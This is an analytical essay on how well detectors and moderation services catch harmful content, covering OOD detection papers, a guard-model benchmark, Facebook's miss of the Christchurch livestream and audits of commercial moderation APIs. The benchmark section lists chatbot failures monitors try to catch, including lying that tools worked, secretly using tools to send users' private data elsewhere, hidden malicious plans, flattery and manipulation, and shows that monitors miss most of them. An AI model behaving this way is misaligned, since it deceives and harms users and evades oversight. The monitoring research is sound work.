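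Some of T3's best results are open to this objection. On harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, its AUROC was above 0.99 without any training on those subjects. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But T3 might flag most text on these subjects as unusual, and the tests contain no harmless prompts from the same collections to rule this out. The same is true of their tests in more than a dozen languages, in each of which T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on one benchmark. A filter that flagged all Japanese text would also score well if the safe prompts were in English.

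On WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if annotators had labelled it harmful or if the dataset marked it as adversarial, meaning that it used the style of an attack. T3 therefore got credit for flagging harmless prompts in that style.

Some evidence favours T3. On OffensEval, it had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for a nearest-neighbour detector and 0.73 for a Mahalanobis detector. If different sources were always easy to separate, these simpler detectors should also have succeeded. T3 evidently detects something that they miss, but this could still be a difference in source. Its batch measures are good at detecting a tight cluster of unfamiliar prompts, and thousands of tweets might form one whether or not they are offensive.

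Ganguly and colleagues ran one test with safe and harmful text from a single source. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which people marked the one they preferred, and treated preferred responses as safe and rejected ones as harmful. No method, including T3, did significantly better than chance. This fits the source explanation, but the test is unusually difficult. Some preferred responses contain lists of profanities, and the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word, so a person who didn't know the labels might also do badly.

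The same collection may also be in T3's training data. The main text lists three sources of safe prompts, but the appendix adds HH-RLHF. If the appendix is right, the data meant to define safety may include some of this toxic material.

### Do the over-refusal tests answer the objection?

A filter that relied on source or style should flag many safe prompts that sound dangerous. OR-Bench tests for this, and does so better than OffensEval because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3's AUROC was 0.934, almost the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. The Gaussian version's FPR@95 of 22.2% was better than DuoGuard's 43.5% but worse than Llama Guard 3's 14.8%. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard is overfitted to this kind of prompt.

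This result suggests that T3 can respond to more than the source. However, the test used a version of T3 refitted on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The version fitted to general instructions might have flagged far more safe prompts. The test therefore applies to an operator who already has thousands of examples of harmless content that a filter is likely to mistake for harmful content. A platform with a large archive of ordinary posts may have such examples, but a filter fitted to them is not the general filter that the paper describes elsewhere.

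They also tested T3 on 46 harmful requests that another team had disguised as innocent questions. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and probably missed two. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions. If the disguised requests share a recognisable style, T3 could have learned to flag that style, and it would then also flag innocent questions written the same way.

Matched harmless controls would resolve much of this uncertainty. For OffensEval, they would be harmless tweets on the same topics, from the same period and with similar slang; for the disguised requests, they would be honest questions about the same subjects in the same form. If T3 flagged the harmful items far more often than their controls, source and style couldn't explain its success. If it flagged both about equally often, the 2.0% would mostly measure how different tweets are from instructions. The controls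 would have to be new to T3, and a fair test would also mix a few harmful items into a large harmless batch, as on a real platform.

### Excluding failures from the training data

Feng and colleagues designed MOOD to avoid a problem that affects most tests of guard models. Companies train these models on huge collections of harmful examples, so an outside tester can't easily find a kind of harm that the models weren't trained on, and any that the tester did find would soon enter the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure. Unlike the experiments that delete categories from a guard model's instructions, this method removes the examples from the training data.

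The failures are things that a chatbot does wrong. In four of them, the prompts also differ from the training data:

- The chatbot obeys a harmful request in disguised form.
- It claims that a software tool worked when the tool failed or didn't exist.
- It secretly uses a tool against the user's interests, for example to send private data to someone else.
- It writes insecure code.

In the other three, the prompts are ordinary and only the response is new. The chatbot reveals a hidden malicious plan in its reasoning, flatters the user to an absurd degree, or manipulates the user into harmful choices. These are not categories of social media post, so the exact rates don't transfer to a platform, but a moderation team could use the same restricted design by leaving out a category of post.

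To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each failure and had a language model judge which conversations matched it. In each test set, between 92.8% and 100% of conversations matched. For most failures, less than 3% of the guard models' training data matched, and they attribute these matches mainly to mistakes by the judge. The exception is manipulation, at 7.8%. They also confirmed that the training and test conversations overlap in length and reading difficulty, so a detector can't simply flag long ones.

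As in the earlier removal experiments, the text used to train the underlying language models before safety training may have described these failures. But Feng and colleagues argue, plausibly, that models learn which behaviour counts as safe mainly during safety training.

### Recall rises from 39% to 45%

For each conversation, the combined monitor adds the two scores:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

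The weight $\lambda$ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. If $\lambda=0.1$, an increase in Mahalanobis distance from 60 to 90 adds 3 to the score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using any of the excluded failures. At the benchmark's false positive rate of 1%, recall with Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, was:

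| Failure | New part | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | Prompt | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Prompt | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Hidden malicious plans | Response | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | Response | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
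| Manipulation | Response | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Nothing | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline result is that OOD detectors raise recall from 39% to 45%. This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught. For the seven excluded failures alone, recall rises from 31% to 38% with the Mahalanobis detector and to 39% with both detectors, so about three in five of these cases still go undetected.

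The guard model did better where the prompts were ordinary and only the response was new. It caught 57% of those three failures on average, and both detectors together caught 67%. Manipulative advice resembles other harmful advice, so what the guard model learned about known harms still helps. Possible leakage in the manipulation data may also have helped. Most detectors that Tint discusses in *PROOD* (2025) look only at the prompt, and Tint points out that they struggle with prompts that seem harmless. Feng and colleagues' detectors instead take the whole conversation as input, so they at least have access to the new response.

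The detectors almost completely missed lies about tools, hidden tool use and insecure code, even though those prompts look very different from the training data. Perplexity failed on the tool conversations because only a few words in a long exchange were odd. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's own features, and Feng and colleagues suggest that these lose distinctions that were irrelevant in training, much as the label blindness theorem predicts. They show that the detector's relative gains are largest for these failures, but the absolute gains are tiny. With the largest Qwen2.5 model, for example, recall on insecure code rose from zero to 3.2%.

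Stricter thresholds reduce the benefit. When Feng and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model's average recall was 33.7%, and the best combination raised it to 36.0%. At 2%, the Mahalanobis detector raised recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. A platform with billions of harmless posts would be closer to the stricter setting. The exact gains are uncertain because the figures come from an appendix table that differs slightly from the main results at 1%.

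### A bigger guard model or more varied data?

Feng and colleagues also compared OOD detection with using a larger model. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger without detectors. That makes detectors attractive for an operator with a limited budget. The comparison is less favourable to detectors with Gemma 2, where the smallest model reached 34.8% with both detectors and a guard model more than 13 times larger reached 40.4% without them.

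More varied training data helped more than either detector. Another experiment added six of the seven excluded failures to the training data and tested the guard model on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on hidden malicious plans and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use. Recall averaged about 52% across all seven failures, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both detectors.

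Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since training on lies about tools helps with hidden tool use. Feng and colleagues compare the results with those of guard models trained on one added failure at a time, and conclude that variety itself helps with some failures but not reliably. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%. Even so, the experiment suggests that an operator who finds new harms and adds them to the training data may gain more than one who only adds a novelty detector.

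### What the Swahili test adds

T3's language tests lack a harmless control, but MOOD includes 500 safe conversations in Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis detector, it was 98.4%. The Mahalanobis detector was responding to the language, and a test with only harmful Swahili conversations would have made this look like excellent recall.

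Adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. However, that average doesn't include any harmful conversations in Swahili. Once the detector accepts Swahili as normal, it may also accept harmful conversations that it would previously have flagged for being in Swahili. The fix also depends on someone noticing the false alarms and checking that the conversations are safe.

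Swahili covers only one kind of harmless novelty. The detectors' largest gain was on disguised requests, which often have an unusual format. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would show how much of the rise from 46.3% to 70.0% came from recognising harm rather than the format. MOOD therefore has a milder version of T3's problem with sources.

### Typicality as a foundation or an addition

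Ganguly and colleagues present typicality as a general basis for safety in a peer-reviewed paper published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. MOOD is a preprint and makes a smaller claim, but its restricted training data and harmless control make it better evidence about new harms. It supports using an OOD detector alongside a guard model rather than instead of one.

The two sets of results may be closer than they first appear. In T3's tests on harmful requests to chatbots, every FPR@95 figure for the HarmBench collection is a multiple of 0.5%. That would be unlikely if the software had counted errors among 15,000 safe prompts, but it makes sense if it counted misses among 200 harmful ones. If it did count misses, T3's Gaussian version caught an average of about 41% of harmful requests across the six collections while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That figure isn't directly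 comparable with MOOD's 45%, which uses different data and a stricter threshold, but it is far below the near-perfect results on tweets.

They also disagree about where a detector should get its features. Ganguly and colleagues argue that training a language model for a specific task damages the structure that OOD detectors need, so they use general encoders. Feng and colleagues found the opposite when they used the Mahalanobis distance. Features from the original Gemma model raised average recall from 38.8% to 40.0% at best, while features from the trained guard model raised it to 44.8%. The guard model's training seems to make some new harms easier to detect and others, such as insecure code, almost impossible to distinguish from safe conversations.

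Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that T3 fails when safe and harmful text overlap, and they suggest pairing it with a model that reasons about a user's intent. On a platform, that second model would have to catch fraudulent job advertisements that read like honest ones, because T3 would be unlikely to flag them.

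## The Christchurch livestream that Facebook's systems did not flag

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's automated systems did not flag the broadcast. Outsiders know a good deal about this failure because Facebook published two accounts of it that month, and a former employee, Frances Haugen, later released an internal review.

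A Facebook vice president, Rosen (2019), gave the fuller of the two accounts in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. He gave no clock times because the police had asked Facebook to withhold some details, but he wrote that the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended, so it lasted about 17 minutes. *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* (2019), by New Zealand's censor, the Classification Office, gives the length as 16 minutes and 55 seconds. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then, people had viewed it about 4,000 times, including fewer than 200 times while it was live. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

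According to Rosen, nobody reported the video while it was live. Business Insider noted a challenge to this claim, though the internal review repeats it. Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently ended videos only if the user reported a suicide. The first report of this video gave a different reason, so it didn't get priority.

### Why the classifier did not flag it

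Rosen gave two reasons why automatic detection failed. First, a classifier needs "many thousands of examples" of the content it should recognise, and footage like this was rare. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, and he wrote that its systems worked very well on those. Second, such footage was hard to distinguish from harmless videos that look similar, such as livestreamed video games. If the system flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might miss a real attack.

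The internal review, dated June 27, 2019, found that the broadcast scored relatively low on Facebook's classifier for graphic violence, according to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*. A slightly lower threshold might therefore not have caught it. The systems also could not detect violations in the first five minutes of a broadcast, but this delay can't explain the whole failure, because the broadcast continued for about twelve more minutes.

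Facebook's public policy director, Neil Potts, told British lawmakers that first-person terror footage "was a type of video we had not seen before", according to NDTV's *Facebook Says First-Person Christchurch Video Foiled AI System*. This is compatible with Rosen's point about video games, because footage filmed from the attacker's viewpoint was new among Facebook's examples of harmful content, while similar-looking footage was common among its harmless videos. If an OOD detector had been trained on, say, a million ordinary livestreams, 50,000 of them shooting games, it might well have placed the attack close to the games and classified it as normal.

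Rosen mentioned games to explain why a more sensitive system would raise too many false alarms, not to say that the classifier had mistaken the attack for one. Other internal documents, which the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, give better evidence of such confusion. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Facebook's tools had labelled livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a carwash.

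The attack therefore fits the pattern of a new harm that looks familiar, although Facebook's taxonomy already covered it under graphic violence and terrorism. The new element was the camera's viewpoint, which makes this closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

The public record also doesn't show whether Facebook used a separate OOD detector. Facebook didn't mention one in either of its March statements, and Gizmodo described only classifiers in its account of the internal review. The case is good evidence that a moderation classifier can miss an unfamiliar form of a known harm, but it can't show how an OOD detector would have performed.

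### Recognising an attack and matching its copies

Once Facebook had the original video, its task changed to finding copies. In the other March statement, *Update on New Zealand*, Sonderby (2019) explained that Facebook had "hashed" the video. A hash is a short digital signature computed from a file. A platform can compare the hash of each upload with those of prohibited videos without working out what the upload shows.

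In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after users posted them. So matching stopped about four-fifths of the copies that Facebook found, although its classifiers had missed the original livestream. These figures exclude any copies that escaped both methods.

Some hashes tolerate small changes. For example, a system might give each picture a 64-bit hash and treat two pictures as copies if their hashes differ by no more than 8 bits. A compressed copy might differ by 3 bits and match, while a phone recording of a television screen might differ by 25 bits and be missed. Users made many such recordings, and some people edited the video to evade detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It responded by also matching the soundtrack, which can identify a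 copy whose picture has changed too much to match.

Other hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, match only identical files, so even a minor edit prevents a match. Google named these two as its hash-matching tools for YouTube in its answers for *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, on how six companies dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material between April 2023 and February 2024. YouTube also used classifiers, so it didn't depend on exact matches alone.

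Altered copies remained a problem for years. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes clips still on Facebook long after the attack, including a black-and-white version and a sped-up one. Five years after the attack, Australians still reported recordings of it to the eSafety Commissioner more often than most other terrorist material. SPLC, a US civil rights group, found that users had also edited attack footage into video games, which makes real violence even harder to tell from games.

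Better matching would have reduced this circulation, but it couldn't have stopped the original broadcast, because no earlier copy existed. A classifier that recognised the attack might still miss a blurred ten-second excerpt. An audit therefore needs to test copy matching and recognition of new attacks separately. If a tester uploads footage whose hash is already in a platform's database, a successful block doesn't show that the platform would recognise a new attack.

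### Collecting first-person footage

Facebook tried to make up for the lack of examples with footage from police and body cameras, military videos, recreational shootings and simulations, some of it supplied by London's Metropolitan Police. A Facebook engineering manager, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *This is how Facebook's AI looks for bad stuff* (2019), called the police videos "incredibly useful" because real attacks provided so little training data.

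According to the internal review, the resulting "First Person Shooter" detection and an improved tool called XrayOC could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds rather than five minutes. But the figure measures only speed, and Gizmodo's account doesn't include recall, a false positive rate or a description of the test videos. If Facebook measured it on the Christchurch video or on footage from the same sources as the training data, it may be a poor guide to how the tools would perform in the next attack. Lee and Kang found this problem with image detectors.

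Later reports give reasons to doubt the new detector. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reported that internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* showed that Facebook's AI "can't consistently identify first-person shooting videos". Some of those findings may date from before the new detector, so they don't prove that it failed. Gizmodo also lists later broadcasts that Facebook's systems did not flag, including two shootings and a bomb threat that a far-right extremist streamed for hours. A detector for first-person shootings was unlikely to catch the bomb threat because it involved no gunfire.

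By the period the eSafety Commissioner examined, Facebook Live and Instagram Live were using video hashing, video, audio and text classifiers, keywords and behavioural signals. YouTube also had classifiers for livestreams. The companies' answers do not show how many attacks these tools would catch. Telegram, WhatsApp and Messenger Rooms had no tools to detect such material in livestreams or video calls. WhatsApp and Messenger Rooms argued that limits on the number of participants reduced the risk, according to the eSafety Commissioner's summary of key findings.

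Meta, Facebook's parent company, also reported that it had found 96.2% of the terrorist and violent extremist material on Facebook's Newsfeed before users reported it. This percentage leaves out material that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall. If automated tools find 962 items, users report 38 and another 500 go unnoticed, the company can still report 96.2%, although its tools found only 64% of the items. A platform could even miss every first-person attack video and still report a high percentage. Rosen's statement that Facebook proactively detected "the vast majority of the content we remove" has the same limitation.

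### Livestreamed attacks since Christchurch

Attackers also livestreamed shootings in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 and in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. The Buffalo gunman used Twitch, a video platform, according to Global News' *YouTube, Roblox say they deleted accounts tied to Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). After both attacks, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, activated a protocol for sharing information and hashes among its members. GIFCT had first used a prototype of the protocol after Christchurch.

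Some killings look quite different from the Christchurch video because the victims were the ones filming. NDTV's *5 Creators Who Got Killed Live on Camera* describes two such cases from 2025, in which gunmen shot people who were livestreaming, one in a beauty salon in Mexico and the other on the Las Vegas Strip. A detector trained on an attacker's viewpoint might miss such footage, but the article doesn't discuss whether the platforms detected it.

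In May 2026, two gunmen who killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego streamed the attack on a private video call on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that someone on that call relayed it over Discord to another person, who recorded it. At least three people watched live, and the recording later spread online. Detection on public livestreaming services couldn't have caught the original call. A limit on participants wouldn't have helped either, because one viewer was enough to pass the video on.

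GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reports that its hash-sharing response began the morning after the Christchurch attack, and that members added about 110 visually distinct items in two days. It reports that they added three after an attack in Bistrița, Romania, in October 2026. The number of items also depends on how much footage exists and how many people edit it, so the lower count doesn't mean that detection had improved. In both cases, members matched the attackers' footage after the violence rather than recognising a new attack as it happened.

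The same kind of response has become common. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten "Perpetrator Content Incidents" in 2026 up to November 10, the latest in Kuching, Malaysia, on October 21. GIFCT uses this label when an attacker's or accomplice's footage circulates online, whether or not anyone broadcast it live, so the list can't be used to count livestreamed attacks. It also doesn't show how many attacks the platforms' classifiers recognised before anyone reported them.

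### What a test before March 2019 would have needed

An outside tester had some reason to look for this gap. By June 2017, people had used Facebook Live to broadcast nearly 50 acts of violence (Reisinger, 2017, *Facebook Live Has Been Used to Stream Nearly 50 Acts of Violence*). First-person shooting games were also well known, so a tester could reasonably have asked whether Facebook could recognise real violence filmed from the same viewpoint.

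The test would have needed real or realistic footage of first-person shootings, which a tester could have taken from police, military and simulated videos that existed before the attack. The small number of real attacks made the gap hard to fix, but a tester could still have found a complete blind spot because testing requires far fewer examples than training. If Facebook's systems had flagged none of 30 representative clips, the tester could have been 95% confident that recall for this kind of footage was below about 10%.

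The tester would also have needed harmless controls, such as shooting games, paintball and target practice, with similar camera movement and picture quality. A system that flagged every first-person video with a gun would have caught the attack but flooded reviewers with game streams. The tester would have had to measure both recall and the false positive rate at the threshold Facebook used for its millions of daily broadcasts.

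The clips would have had to be absent from Facebook's hash database, last longer than five minutes, and go through the live system, not just the ordinary upload system. Some should have begun with ordinary scenes, since the Christchurch video starts with a car journey.

An outsider could hardly have broadcast such clips to the public, because viewers might have believed they were real and called the police. A private test with Facebook's cooperation would have been safer, and the tester could also have seen the classifier's scores. With only black-box access, a tester who saw a stream stay online couldn't have known whether the classifier had missed it or a reviewer hadn't reached it yet.

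Even this test depended on someone thinking of first-person footage. A tester who used ordinary examples of graphic violence and terrorist propaganda might have found nothing wrong because, according to Rosen, Facebook's systems worked very well in those areas.

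## Black-box audits of commercial moderation services

Several companies sell automated moderation that anyone can test, whereas outsiders had little chance to test Facebook's systems before the Christchurch attack. A customer's software sends a text or image to the service through an application programming interface (API) and receives scores, often one for each harm category. The customer decides what score is high enough to block a post, such as 0.7 for hate. An auditor can use the same access to submit thousands of items that people have already labelled and count the service's mistakes. Researchers have found large gaps this way in services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

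### Short tests with harmless contrasts

Researchers usually test hate speech classifiers by measuring accuracy or F1 on held-out examples from a public dataset. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued in *HateCheck* that this makes specific weaknesses hard to find and can overestimate how well a model will do on other data. They proposed functional tests instead, with short test cases for each of 29 things a classifier should be able to do. They based the list on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups.

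All the cases for one ability share the same correct label. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". A classifier that flags every use of the word "hate" gets all cases of the first kind right and all cases of the second kind wrong. Scoring each ability separately makes such a failure obvious, whereas overall accuracy can hide it. If all 29 abilities had the same number of cases, a model could fail one completely and still be right about 97% of the time.

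*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends HateCheck to ten languages, explains that the harmless cases share words with the hateful ones but are clearly not hateful. Some quote a hateful sentence to condemn it, which researchers call counter-speech. The harmless cases are a form of matched control. For money-laundering recruitment, a tester might pair "Receive payments in your own bank account and forward them for a 5% fee" with the harmless "Process payments at our office for a fixed salary".

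Using HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues found serious weaknesses in research models and two commercial ones, including Perspective API, the toxicity service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Perspective API had fewer problems than the research models but still struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. It also notes that HateCheck did not cover dialects. Only one of the 29 abilities HateCheck tests concerns implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs or threats. For example, a sentence in another dataset links the melanin in people's skin to their worth without naming any race.

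### Five services, four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger audit between March and August 2024, with over five million queries. They tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective API on four public datasets, using roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items:

| Dataset | Items | Content |
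|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 50,000 | Long comments, explicit hate |
| HateXplain | 14,000 | Short posts, explicit hate |
| SBIC | 33,000 | Implicit hate and stereotypes, written by people |
| ToxiGen | 7,800 | Implicit hate, partly machine-generated |

The services don't share a taxonomy, so the auditors had to decide which scores to compare. For each dataset, they picked the categories that best matched its labels and used the highest score among them. If a service gave a comment 0.3 for "insult" and 0.6 for "hate speech", its score was 0.6. They measured under-moderation as the share of hateful items that a service missed, and over-moderation as its false positive rate. They also calculated AUROC. The table gives recall first, then the false positive rate:

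| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.9% / 7.5% | 80.0% / 44.2% | 74.9% / 12.9% | 48.1% / 7.2% |
| Google | 98.2% / 58.4% | 96.0% / 76.8% | 77.6% / 50.3% | 64.5% / 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 71.9% / 20.4% | 89.7% / 61.2% | 58.0% / 32.0% | 36.1% / 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 74.4% / 17.1% | 91.1% / 41.1% | 46.6% / 9.0% | 66.8% / 5.6% (doubtful) |
| Perspective | 79.1% / 3.3% | 79.4% / 42.3% | 45.0% / 21.8% | 24.6% / 1.2% |

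The published error rates for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen can't be right, because on a balanced dataset they would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the same row of the table gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, gave a false positive rate of 33.2% and a miss rate of 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. If 33.2% is a misprint for 3.32%, the accuracy and the F1 score both match the published ones. OpenAI's service therefore probably caught about 44% of the hateful items, rather than the two thirds implied by the published error rates.

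With that correction, four of the five services missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen. Perspective's recall fell the furthest, from 79.1% on Civil Comments to 24.6% on ToxiGen. Google caught the most hate but flagged 39.1% of the harmless items. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts.

Some of these misses come from the threshold rather than the model. Perspective's AUROC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so it usually scored hateful items higher than harmless ones. Its false positive rate was only 1.2%, so a customer would have room to lower the threshold. But customers get little help choosing one. Perspective gave some guidance, while Google's documentation warned that "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

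The audit also measured the services rather than the platforms that use them. A platform can choose its own threshold and send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Campaign groups have tested that whole moderation process by submitting advertisements to live platforms.

### Errors by target group

A moderation service can do well on average and still give one group little protection, so Hartmann and colleagues repeated the comparison for eight groups. They used a "pinned" AUROC, for which half of the test items concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. This makes the groups easier to compare, because each is tested alongside items from the same dataset.

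Google had the lowest pinned AUROCs. On HateXplain, it got 0.31 for content about Jewish people and 0.42 for content about Muslims, so it tended to give harmless items higher scores than hateful ones. On ToxiGen, it got 0.41 for content about disability. Microsoft's lowest was 0.49, for content about LGBTQIA+ people on ToxiGen, while OpenAI stayed between 0.82 and 0.93 for every group on that dataset.

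ToxiGen contained 400 items about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385. At least 185 of the 200 harmless items must therefore have been false positives. The auditors' choice of categories might be the cause. Google's taxonomy includes topics unrelated to hate, such as "Religion & belief" and "Health". If the auditors counted those scores, ordinary sentences about Judaism or disability would be classed as hateful, and Jewish and disabled people are two of the groups for which Google did worst. However, the auditors report that Google's false positive rate stayed high when they tried other combinations of categories. In 2024, they also wrote that they could not entirely rule out an error of their own.

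The evidence is less clear on which groups are most affected by missed hate speech. The abstract of the 2025 paper singles out implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, while its results section puts more emphasis on disability, with Asian and Latinx people also at risk. The table of results by group doesn't resolve this difference because it reports pinned AUROC, which combines missed hate with wrongly flagged content.

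A second experiment avoided some of these problems by changing one word at a time. Hartmann and colleagues took 34 words for marginalised groups and paired each with a word for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight". They swapped the words in otherwise identical sentences and subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's. For "Being Christian is fun" and "Being Jewish is fun", the average scores across services were 0.36 and 0.40, a difference of −0.04. A negative difference means that the sentence naming the marginalised group was scored as more hateful.

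Differences were small for some groups and mostly in the opposite direction for Latinx people. LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest negative effect in every sample and service. The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, which is enough to turn a harmless sentence with a score of 0.3 into a violation when the threshold is 0.5.

With this design, auditors do not need to judge whether the sentence is hateful, since only the difference matters. However, it measures bias rather than recall, so a service could treat "gay" and "straight" identically and still miss every implicit insult.

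### Why implicit hate gets through

To find which words were responsible, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and measures how the score changes. Suppose a service gives "gay people" a score of 0.7, "gay" alone 0.6, "people" alone 0.1, and a text with both words hidden 0.1. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.5 when "people" is hidden and by 0.6 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.55. By the same calculation, "people" contributes 0.05.

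Words for groups, such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews", contributed heavily to false positives. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health", lowered the scores of the hateful items that the services missed. The services seem to rely on explicit cues, which implicit hate lacks.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 1,086 missed items and 928 false positives. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, another 8% to 15% to unusual or indirect names for the target group, and no more than 3% to spelling tricks. A service can therefore miss hate that its taxonomy covers because the writer used a new name for a familiar target. This is a covariate shift, like the camera viewpoint in the Christchurch video.

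The same exercise casts some doubt on the headline figures. For each service, the researchers judged 7% to 12% of the "missed" items not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, either about the label or about why the service had missed the item. They disagreed with ToxiGen's labels more often than with those of the other dataset they read. Even if label errors in ToxiGen were twice as common, they couldn't explain a miss rate of 75%, but small differences between services may not be meaningful.

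### What a small budget buys

Independent auditors often have little money. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues promise guidance on sampling with limited resources but never set out a strategy. Their practice in the two audits is still instructive.

Both audits used samples with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. If 1% of comments on a site are hateful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten hateful ones, while a balanced sample of the same size contains 500 and so estimates recall with far less sampling error. However, precision is much higher in a balanced sample than it would be on the site.

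A dataset that is balanced overall can still have too few items about some groups. The Civil Comments sample had 6,170 items about women but only 130 about Latinx people, so each of the 65 hateful ones accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of recall for that group. An auditor who cares about small groups has to set a minimum number of items for each one.

The 2024 audit also included a dataset without group labels and used a classifier trained to add them. The classifier was only about 78% accurate, so its mistakes about which group a text targeted could have obscured real differences between groups. The 2025 audit replaced that dataset with SBIC.

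With word swaps, an auditor can reuse simple sentences without paying anyone to label them. The 34 word pairs and a set of templates produced 25,738 sentence pairs. SHAP needs many queries for each text, which makes it much more expensive. Hartmann and colleagues applied it only to the services' mistakes on two datasets. That still took over a million queries, and the requests to Perspective and Microsoft ran continuously for two weeks.

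A buyer who only wants recall and false positive rates can leave SHAP out. One pass through the four datasets, which contain about 105,000 items, would cost about $42 at Microsoft's listed price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls. Perspective was free but allowed one query per second, so a pass would have taken about 29 hours. For future audits, Hartmann and colleagues recommend active auditing, which concentrates queries on the items likely to provide the most evidence.

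### AI-generated images

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides newer evidence on images. The researchers used a language model to rewrite news captions as requests for five kinds of harmful picture, then gave the requests to five image generators. Eight people labelled a sample of 1,500 images, including 250 made from the original captions as a harmless comparison. The researchers then tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's guard model ShieldGemma. The paper's citations for ShieldGemma point to the image version.

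At a threshold of 0.5, with even mildly harmful images counted as harmful, the results were as follows (recall first, then precision):

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexually explicit | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
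| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

The percentages imply that OpenAI's service found only 14 of the 94 images that showed self-harm. It raised just one false alarm, so its precision was high, but precision alone would be a misleading measure of how well it finds self-harm. Rekognition found 61 of the 94 but raised nearly 290 false alarms. Neither result would suit a platform that wanted to find most self-harm images without overwhelming its reviewers.

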